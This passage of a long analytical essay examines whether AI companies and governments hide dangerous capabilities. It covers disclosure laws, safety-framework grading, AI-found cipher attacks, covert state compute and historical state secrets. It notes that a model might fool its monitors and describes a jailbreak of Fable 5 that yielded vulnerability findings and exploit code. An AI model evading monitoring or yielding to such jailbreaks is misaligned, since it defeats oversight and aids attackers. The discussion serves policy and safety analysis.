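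- **Capabilities:** how the model compares with public ones, for example whether it is much better at hacking, and what share of the company's internal computing goes to it.
- **Usage:** what tasks it does, and whether it works without human direction for minutes, hours or days.
- **Safeguards:** how staff monitor it, and whether they have tested if it can fool the monitors.
- **Governance:** who has access, what uses the company forbids, and what happens when the model misbehaves.

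Publishing the answers could cause harm. Details of the monitoring could help a person evade it, or the model itself if it had aims of its own. News that a rival had moved much of its computing to internal research could push other companies to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest publishing summaries, delaying the release of some facts, and giving the sensitive details only to regulators or to outside experts under non-disclosure agreements. They would like companies to report benchmark scores with every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

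Companies already publish some test results for models they withhold from the general public. Anthropic did so in detail for Mythos Preview, so publishing an internal model's scores is clearly feasible. Companies may be less inclined to do so when they have no launch to publicise.

### Two attempts to grade the companies

A few research groups have tried to measure openness systematically. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, based on risk management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each score with quotations.

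Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether a company kept its commitments.

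Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, so these percentages do not measure how much the companies conceal. A company can do more or less than it promises. The benchmark is demanding, since it assumes that AI companies should match industries with decades of practice, and the scoring involved some judgement. At least one company, Anthropic, has since rewritten its framework. But the finding about vague wording fits Mowshowitz's observation in 2026 that Anthropic had published many numbers without saying which would have changed its decision.

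The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scores companies on what they disclose. In its 2025 edition, which used 100 indicators, the average score fell to 40 from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may come from the addition of new indicators and several new companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Because the index covers subjects as varied as training data, computing power and the effects of a model after release, it is a good measure of general openness but a poor guide to weapons-relevant findings. IBM's high score is weak evidence about hidden dangers, because IBM does not make the most capable models.

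### Publishing attacks on encryption

Cryptography is a more direct test of what a company does with a dangerous discovery, because the discovery is a method of attack. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that Mythos Preview had found mostly on its own, at a cost of about $100,000 each.

One attack was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer prove that a message or website is authentic. HAWK's designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition. In about 60 hours, Mythos found a symmetry in the underlying mathematics that nobody had exploited. This cut the estimated work needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but weaker than their designers had thought.

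The other attack was on a simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and Mythos attacked a version with seven. Academics often attack reduced versions like this to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos made the best previous attack of this type 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still impractical, because the attacker would need the victim to encrypt about 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing.

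Neither attack threatens a system in use, so Anthropic could publish almost everything. It released both papers, demonstration code for the HAWK attack, and the model's written reasoning from when it found the main idea for the AES attack. Before publishing, Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and to companies.

Anthropic held back the details of several later results. The most striking is an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of the cipher LEA, which finds the key in under an hour on an ordinary modern desktop. The best earlier method needed 2^86 steps. The results also include an attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent and small improvements against other algorithms. Anthropic says it withheld the details because it has not finished checking the results. This is plausible, since Mythos took a week to find the AES attack and two researchers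 then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. It is hard to call this concealment, because Anthropic named the ciphers and said how far the main attacks reached.

Anthropic left open what researchers should do if a model broke a cipher that people relied on, and said the answer would need input from universities, governments and industry. People can't always replace a cipher quickly, especially in old equipment, so the usual practice of publishing a flaw after fixing it would work less well than it does for flaws in a web browser.

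### What the law requires, and who gets to read it

Until recently, companies disclosed all this voluntarily. Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The state would have little to enforce if a company had promised only to "consider" a step.

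SB 53 lets a developer redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the full text for five years. This partly solves the problem that all redactions look the same. If the rule covers Anthropic's risk reports, a bare label such as "[Appendix redacted]" might not satisfy it.

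California requires developers to report risks from their internal models to state officials, but not to the public. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so journalists cannot obtain them through a records request.

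In the European Union, too, regulators see more than the public does. The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and they can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model. The public gets summaries at most, and only where these would help to assess or reduce the risks. Companies may remove commercially sensitive details from the summaries, along with anything that would weaken their safeguards. Officials have been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

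The code also requires companies to describe how they have used a model internally, including to develop other models. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies which facts about internal use a company must disclose. A report may therefore meet the requirement but give a regulator little information about what an unreleased model can do.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, resembles California's law and was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours.

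SB 53 also meets some of the demands in the *Right to Warn* letter. It protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager who can act on it, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. New York's act seems to leave employees to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The letter also called for protection for employees who go public after every other channel has failed. SB 53 does not provide this, so an employee who gave a hidden test result to a newspaper would have to rely on some other law.

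## Are secret state programmes ahead, and how long do their secrets last?

People who say the government is years ahead of what the public has seen may mean that a state has secretly trained a stronger general-purpose model than any company has, or that it has applied publicly known models to weapons, codes or intelligence and kept the findings secret. Training a stronger model would take huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, but producing secret findings might take only a few dozen people with security clearances and access to a commercial model.

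Evidence of secret findings does not show that a secret model exists, though people sometimes offer it as if it did. Fortune (2024) revealed that American agencies were using generative AI in 2019, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A contractor called Rhombus Power used it to summarise evidence for possible criminal cases in Sable Spear, an operation against Chinese fentanyl trafficking. OpenAI published GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, in the same year, so the agencies were early users of a known technique and did not have a three-year lead in technology. Their use of it stayed secret for about five years.

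### Agencies that want what the companies have

Most of the public evidence suggests that American agencies are behind the companies. In The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), President Trump told agencies to bring in new models faster to close the "capability gap" between what the public can use and what their own staff can. They must adapt commercial or open-source models where they can, but may build their own where security or the mission rules those out. He also ordered a plan to give agencies "adequate access to advanced computing resources", which suggests that some of them lacked it. The memorandum has a classified annex, so the public part may leave out any secret programme that already exists.

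Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that AI comes "almost exclusively" from the private sector, whereas the government paid for work on nuclear weapons and space. He worried that other countries would learn to use American AI for military purposes before America did. He also said he had never worked in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, so he may not have known everything they were doing.

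In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not say which models the agency already used, or whether any company had given it an unreleased one. In Britain, Jarvis (2026) told AI companies in *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026* that government could not replicate their engineering talent and commercial speed, and asked them to help build the country's cyber defences. In May the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, said the agency had spent the last few months building defences that use AI agents, CyberScoop reported.

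An agency with a secret model would have good reason to talk as if it had none, but it would find it harder to fake its reaction to losing a commercial one. Early in 2026 the Pentagon banned Anthropic's products because the company would not let the military use them for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic then announced its Mythos model. "Panic set in," a former official told the New York Times, in an article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos, finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder, and another former official said giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament". The NSA was allowed to keep using it. Anthropic has also placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model, according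 to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*.

If the NSA already had a better hacking model, it would have had little reason to fight its own department over this one, so the fight is decent evidence that it had no such model. However, the officials who panicked may not have been cleared for every programme, and a small, very secret group might have a model that it does not share with the people who defend the Pentagon's networks. Such a model would give the rest of the government little advantage.

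### The test on classified systems

On 11 June 2026 Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate hearing that Mythos had needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director.

The defence editor of The Economist later gave a less dramatic account, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). He wrote that a US official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd, and that the work was a red-team exercise the government's own testers ran on its internal networks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* carries an Associated Press story, possibly based on the same official's account, in which Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within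 hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, points out that the AP's account rests on one unnamed person.

Even the modest version is some evidence that the government does not have a stronger model. A state that had one would presumably have already run it on its own classified networks and fixed the flaws it found, leaving fewer for Mythos to find. This evidence is limited because outsiders do not know whether the flaws were new to the government. Agencies often know about weaknesses they have not fixed. An agency might also keep its best attack tools from its own testers so that fewer people know about them.

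The same number is missing from another test, in which the NSA ran Mythos on Microsoft's software and compared it with the agency's other tools. Officials were impressed by Mythos's speed, but eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* notes that they did not say whether the agency already knew about the flaws Mythos found. If it knew about nearly all of them, its secret knowledge of Microsoft's software was well ahead of the model, but if it knew about few, a company had overtaken the agency. Either answer would be valuable to outsiders, including the Chinese government.

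### What a hidden training programme would need

A secret model as good as the public ones would need a large training run, and large training runs are hard to hide. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculates that a covert two-year run of 10^27 arithmetic operations would need about 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. It would draw about 32 megawatts of electricity, as much as 26,000 American homes, and the chips and cooling would fill at least 5,000 square metres. Satellites can readily detect computing sites above about 10 megawatts, and only around fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power to disguise one this size.

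Parshall allows two years because a longer run would be a waste, since someone who started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. His formula for the longest run worth starting is

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance for the money, of algorithmic efficiency and of spending. But the two years assume a treaty that slows AI research down. At the current rates he cites, hardware improves 1.37 times a year and algorithms 3 times. The natural logarithms of these are about 0.31 and 1.10, which makes T about 0.71 years, or eight and a half months, even if spending does not grow at all. Finishing the same run in that time would take about 57,000 H100s and 92 megawatts.

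That would still not put a state ahead for long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, projects that the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years if trends continue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so 2.5 million would draw more than 3,000 megawatts. Newer chips would cut this, perhaps by half, but the site or sites would still be among the largest electricity users in any country.

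Smaller programmes could escape notice. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how countries might enforce AI agreements, concludes that facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. It does not rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000, and it finds that about a million of the roughly 20 million chips produced cannot be accounted for. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a navy could in principle power a hidden site of 100,000 H100s without using the grid. Such a site would have 4% of the chips in Epoch AI's projected run.

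A government could perhaps hide a secret programme better in a data center that the public already knows about. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* maps 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, but 404 Media reports that the group told readers even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it. If a government rented a site through a company, satellite images wouldn't reveal the programme, but the company's engineers would be additional people who might leak the secret.

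Money and staff are harder to assess. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) counted more than $5.8 billion earmarked for Pentagon work by nine AI firms in the last fiscal year. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion, and that site has only 7% of the capacity of the largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The visible Pentagon money would therefore not cover even the Huawei site, and most of it presumably pays for software and services. The American intelligence budget is more than $100 billion a year and its details are secret, so it could in principle fund a hidden programme. The programme would also have to recruit researchers whom the companies pay extremely well, and their colleagues might notice when they stopped publishing.

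China could perhaps keep the people involved quiet more easily, but it has fewer chips. Horinger holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, limits how many more Huawei can make. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Outside estimates of what China already has are so uncertain that ChinaTalk, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, hopes the US government secretly has a better one.

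Some commentators suspect a hidden Chinese programme anyway. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that a huge military complex near the capital could house one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as people across most tasks. The article says there is no public evidence of large AI computing facilities at the complex, but adds that a covert programme would conceal such evidence. That is true, but the same argument could be made about any large building in China, so it is not evidence that this complex houses an AGI programme.

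### Known models on secret problems

The evidence for secret findings is much better. Officials told the New York Times that the NSA is using Mythos to test American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An agency that searches foreign networks with a strong hacking model for months will almost certainly find weaknesses, and it will not publish them.

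Less is public about the laboratories that design and maintain American nuclear weapons. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. Sandia is developing AI tools to detect threats and support decisions in nuclear command and control. Lawrence Livermore uses advanced computing to track the spread of weapons. Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 to work with industry on "transformational" models. That is about 2% of Horinger's cost, so it could pay to adapt existing models but not to train a rival to the best ones.

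The laboratories have data that the companies lack. They hold decades of archived results, and their supercomputers simulate nuclear reactions and weapons effects in more detail than anyone else can. CSIS describes a loop in which AI helps design a simulation, the supercomputer runs it, and the output trains the next model. A model trained on such data might answer questions about warheads that no public model could, even if it were worse at everything else.

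The Pentagon has planned something similar. The Decoder reports that until 2026, AI models could read classified data to answer questions but could not be trained on it. Training, unlike reading, changes a model's parameters, so the secrets become part of the model. Under the plan, companies such as OpenAI and xAI would train copies of their models on classified data in accredited data centers, after a trial with unclassified data. The result would be a secret model, so the two claims about state programmes overlap here. But it would be a copy of a commercial model with added knowledge of surveillance reports or battlefield assessments, and there is no particular reason to expect it to reason better than the original.

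No public source shows what this work has found, including whether a model has improved a warhead, discovered a fault in the stockpile or changed an estimate of another country's weapons. The New York Times says that agencies have spent billions on uses that include testing "nuclear codes" against AI attacks, but it gives no results. The rules on Restricted Data would keep both a nuclear breakthrough and a long series of disappointments secret.

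Chinese military research looks rather similar from outside. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, including some at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's openly available Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Reuters learned of it from their public paper. The Washington Times (July 2025) described a report by the intelligence firm Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project that mapped 207 Chinese AI data centers. One of them, an underwater facility off Hainan, runs systems based on DeepSeek's models and involves companies with military connections.

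In both examples, people with military ties used a commercial model. The examples are evidence about work that China's researchers publish or fail to hide. They do not show what the army does with models on its closed networks, whether it has tried them on weapons design, or what its hackers have found. Neither example concerns biological or chemical weapons.

### Four old secrets

The history of public-key cryptography gives some indication of how long a state can keep a finding to itself. The technique lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages, because each publishes one key and keeps another private. James Ellis of GCHQ showed in an internal paper of 1970 that this was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea independently in 1976, and the academics Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published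 essentially Cocks's method, now called RSA, in 1977. GCHQ did not reveal its own work until 1997.

Differential cryptanalysis attacks a cipher by making small changes to the input and studying how the output changes. IBM's designers knew about it by 1974, while working on the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard. The NSA already knew about it, and IBM kept it secret at the agency's request. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990 and found that the standard resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that this resistance was deliberate.

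The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed biological weapons, in about 1973, the year after it signed the treaty banning them. Western governments had suspicions, especially after anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they learned the scale of the programme only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons work in 1992.

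In the Nth Country Experiment, the Livermore laboratory tested how well secrecy protected the design of the atomic bomb. Starting in May 1964, it paid three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They chose an implosion bomb, the more difficult type, and finished in April 1967 after about three person-years of work. Judging by the heavily redacted summary, the laboratory's experts thought the design credible.

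| Secret | State or contractor had it | Outsiders had it | Public learned that the state had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 (6 years) | 1997 (27 years) |
| The method now called RSA | 1973 | 1977 (4 years) | 1997 (24 years) |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 (at least 16 years) | 1994 (at least 20 years) |
| Biopreparat | About 1973 | Does not apply | 1992 (about 19 years) |
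| Design of an implosion bomb | 1945 | 1967 (at most 22 years) | 1945 (three weeks) |

Outsiders took between 4 and 22 years to get the same thing, which indicates how far ahead of the public a state can get. The other column of lags, how long the public took to find out, is more relevant to whether a secret programme could be running now. That took about two decades or more in every case except the bomb, which the United States revealed by using it.

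The 22 years for the bomb are an upper limit, because three clever physicists might have been able to work out the design long before Livermore ran its experiment. The task was also easier than a real weapons programme, because laboratory staff told the physicists how their proposed explosive tests would have turned out, and the physicists did not have to obtain plutonium.

Biopreparat is evidence that large programmes do not always leak. It employed tens of thousands of people and Western satellites could see its buildings, but a vaccine factory and a weapons factory look much the same from above. A data center whose users are unknown poses a similar problem. The Soviet Union could also stop its scientists from travelling, publishing or changing employer, which would be difficult for a government recruiting AI researchers in San Francisco.

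The two cryptographic secrets date from a time when few people outside government worked on the subject. Many thousands of people outside government now research AI, and several rich companies are competing to find the same things. That should shorten a state's lead, at least where the work doesn't depend on secret data.

### Months of exclusive use

The lag between closed AI models and open ones, which anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how long an AI ability stays exclusive. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Semafor puts the general gap at less than a year, and American experts told the New York Times that China was perhaps six months or less behind.

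Suppose an agency gets a new closed model 30 days before the company's trusted partners, as Executive Order 14409 allows, and the public release comes soon afterwards. Based on the British figures, the agency would have roughly five to eight months before an equally good hacking model was available to everyone, including its adversaries, compared with the four years GCHQ had with Cocks's method.

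The lag varies with the ability. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that can compromise Firefox, was available to download by about the end of August. But in the July tests on Chrome's software, another Chinese model, Kimi K3, never gained full control, while the best American models did so about half the time. Some developers also hope to catch up by combining models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Japan's Sakana AI claims its Fugu Ultra system reaches the level of Mythos by switching between publicly available models.

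A state may keep an AI ability to itself for a longer or shorter time than it keeps a finding made with that ability secret. Once a strong hacking model is available to download, anyone can use it to look for flaws, but someone still has to point it at the right network. A flaw that the NSA found with Mythos might therefore stay secret for years after the model was out of date, or a routine update might remove it the next morning. A result that rests on data from nuclear tests could stay exclusive for decades, because an open model would not have the data.

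### Secrets that never came out

Any such table has a serious flaw, because it can include only secrets that have been revealed. The longest-kept secrets are the most likely to be missing, so the lags here are probably too short. Someone who compiled the table in 1985 would have left out GCHQ's work, differential cryptanalysis and Biopreparat, because the public had not heard of them, and might have concluded that states rarely stayed ahead for long. Today's table would likewise omit a finding from 1990 that stays secret until 2040.

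The list also omits short-lived secrets. If a laboratory classified a result and a graduate student published it three weeks later, historians probably did not write about it. Including such cases would lower the average, but nobody knows how many there are.

The British institute counted from the day each closed model was released, so its AI figures leave out the earlier period when the company's staff, and sometimes government testers, already had the model. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, so this kind of count would not include it.

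## What hidden findings showed once outsiders could check them

Outsiders could later check, at least in part, some claims that rested on hidden evidence. The most recent AI case began on 11 June 2026, when Amazon called Trump administration officials about a report it had not published.

### How Fable 5 went offline

Two days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should block. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

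Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand, and nobody had objected. But officials now spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, at 1 p.m. on Friday they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details.

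At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department imposing export controls on both models. The controls barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order.

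The administration and Anthropic described Amazon's findings very differently. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which mostly gives the administration's side, reports that the workaround gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic said the demonstration had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. Anyone with the report could have judged which description was more accurate, but very few people had it.

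### The people who had read the report

One of them was Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She created the first programmes at Microsoft and the Pentagon that pay outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic sent her the report privately. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. She thought it showed ordinary defensive work, and that Anthropic could not block such work without making the model worse at repairing software.

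She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her, and it probably would not have sent the report to someone it expected to side with the government. She had also spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders from earlier export controls, so she was unlikely to welcome new controls.

It is not clear how many others saw the document. In a PBS interview on 16 June, produced by Sy and Hudgins, Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal said that "a lot of" security experts who had seen it thought the government had overreacted. That conflicts with Moussouris being the only expert who had seen it. More copies may have circulated by then, or Ramkumar may have counted people who knew the report only from descriptions.

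CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". According to Moussouris, her colleagues had not read the report when they signed. The letter is therefore useful evidence of what practitioners thought of the model, but it tells us almost nothing about Amazon's findings.

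### The same results from weaker models

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and tested other models on the same problems. Several less capable models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even its small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration of an attack.

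If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers only what other available models already offered, and export controls on Fable could not have kept that ability from anyone who had Kimi. But Anthropic badly wanted its model back, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison without the report. Amazon has declined to discuss what it told officials.

A task that every model can do also can't show which model is the most dangerous. Amazon's problems were too easy to test Mythos-class hacking skills, so Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* goes too far in treating the comparison as support for the view that those skills were oversold.

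Officials may have worried less about the flaws in the report than about future jailbreaks. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, the report convinced them that jailbreaks giving access to the dangerous abilities were imminent. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models had not passed the bar that Mythos set, which would explain why the order covered only Anthropic's. The worry about future jailbreaks is a coherent reason for caution, but it is a forecast that Amazon's report could support only weakly.

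### What CAISI thought, and why the controls ended

Anthropic says researchers at CAISI examined both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not seem to have published its own statement, so its opinion is public only through Anthropic, the company it was testing.

That opinion is awkward for the government, because the original safeguards were in place when it acted. In July Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau at the Commerce Department handles export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said other departments had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to.

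CAISI may have formed its good opinion only after 12 June, or it may have held that opinion earlier and its superiors acted anyway, since even very strong safeguards might be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model. The date and text of its assessment would show which, but neither is public.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing the "diversion risks now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

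When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws. The repair therefore closed a gap in Fable's safeguards, but if Anthropic's comparison is accurate, it did very little to limit what attackers could do. Tom's Hardware adds that a filter tuned to one known technique does nothing to stop undiscovered ones.

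Everyone involved had something at stake. Amazon's warning is more credible because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and could expect to lose money from a shutdown, but it also competes with Anthropic in selling AI. Anthropic relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares after a funding round in May that valued it at $965 billion, according to Bove's (2026) *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The administration had been fighting the company since the dispute over military uses of its models. Senator Mark Warner publicly asked whether national security concerns were driving the order "or something else".

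Officials' explanation of the order makes it weaker evidence of danger. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if the company had taken the matter seriously. Anthropic's side denies that it refused to fix anything. If the officials are right, the order was partly a reaction to the company's attitude, and outsiders who took it as a measure of the model's abilities misread it.

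The public evidence is against the claim that Amazon had unlocked Fable's full hacking abilities. But nearly all of that evidence came through Anthropic, and the central document is still unpublished. Three older disputes about secret evidence of weapons lasted longer, and outsiders eventually learned more about each.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident in the Soviet Union. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in Sverdlovsk.

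The State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, now public, shows that by March 1980 the intelligence agencies believed an accident at the site had caused an outbreak, probably of pulmonary anthrax. They also believed that the quantity released was too large for any peaceful purpose and that the Soviets very probably still had an active biological weapons programme there. The State Department agreed about the accident but thought the evidence for current production was inadequate.

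The United States made the accusation public but kept most of the evidence secret. The Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat and kept investigators out of the city, and *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* mentions reports that the KGB destroyed most of the hospital records.

The CIA showed its evidence to an outsider, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had long campaigned for a ban on biological weapons. He found it unconvincing. Much of it came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 Meselson called the Soviet explanation "completely plausible", and the next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported that explanation.

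Meselson later helped to prove himself wrong. After President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak, Meselson took a team to the city that June and returned in 1993. The team examined autopsy slides that showed damage typical of inhaled anthrax and worked out where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reports that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak, a pattern that contaminated meat would not have produced.

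About fifteen years after the accident, fieldwork thus confirmed the main American claim, but not every part of it. Because people kept dying for nearly two months, the analysts had assumed that some victims caught anthrax later from meat. Forgotten research from the 1950s showed that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms, so the airborne release could also account for the later deaths.

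The size of the release remained in dispute. Meselson estimated that it was between a few milligrams and a gram, which would have been compatible with defensive research that the treaty allowed. American specialists thought it must have been pounds. Wampler and Blanton conclude that the American allegations had understated the problem posed by the Soviet programme as a whole.

### Yellow rain

In a speech in West Berlin on 13 September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Southeast Asia with toxins made by fungi. *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) and *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) both begin with this speech. A report to Congress in March 1982 charged Laotian and Vietnamese forces with using the toxins against Hmong villages in Laos and against the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. Refugees had described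 a sticky yellow liquid falling from aircraft, and the US government alleged that more than 10,000 people had died.

The accusation rested on refugees' testimony, intelligence reports and laboratory findings of toxins in a few samples. Outsiders could examine some of this evidence, but they learned only later about results that cast doubt on the accusation. Government laboratories in the United States and Britain had tested many other samples for the toxins and found none. An American team that interviewed refugees in Thailand between 1983 and 1985 could not corroborate the alleged attacks.

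Independent scientists meanwhile looked at the yellow spots under a microscope and saw that the spots were largely pollen with its contents digested, which is what honeybee droppings look like. In 1984 Meselson and a bee specialist went to Thailand and found that wild honeybees there leave their nests in swarms and defecate together, producing a shower of yellow drops.

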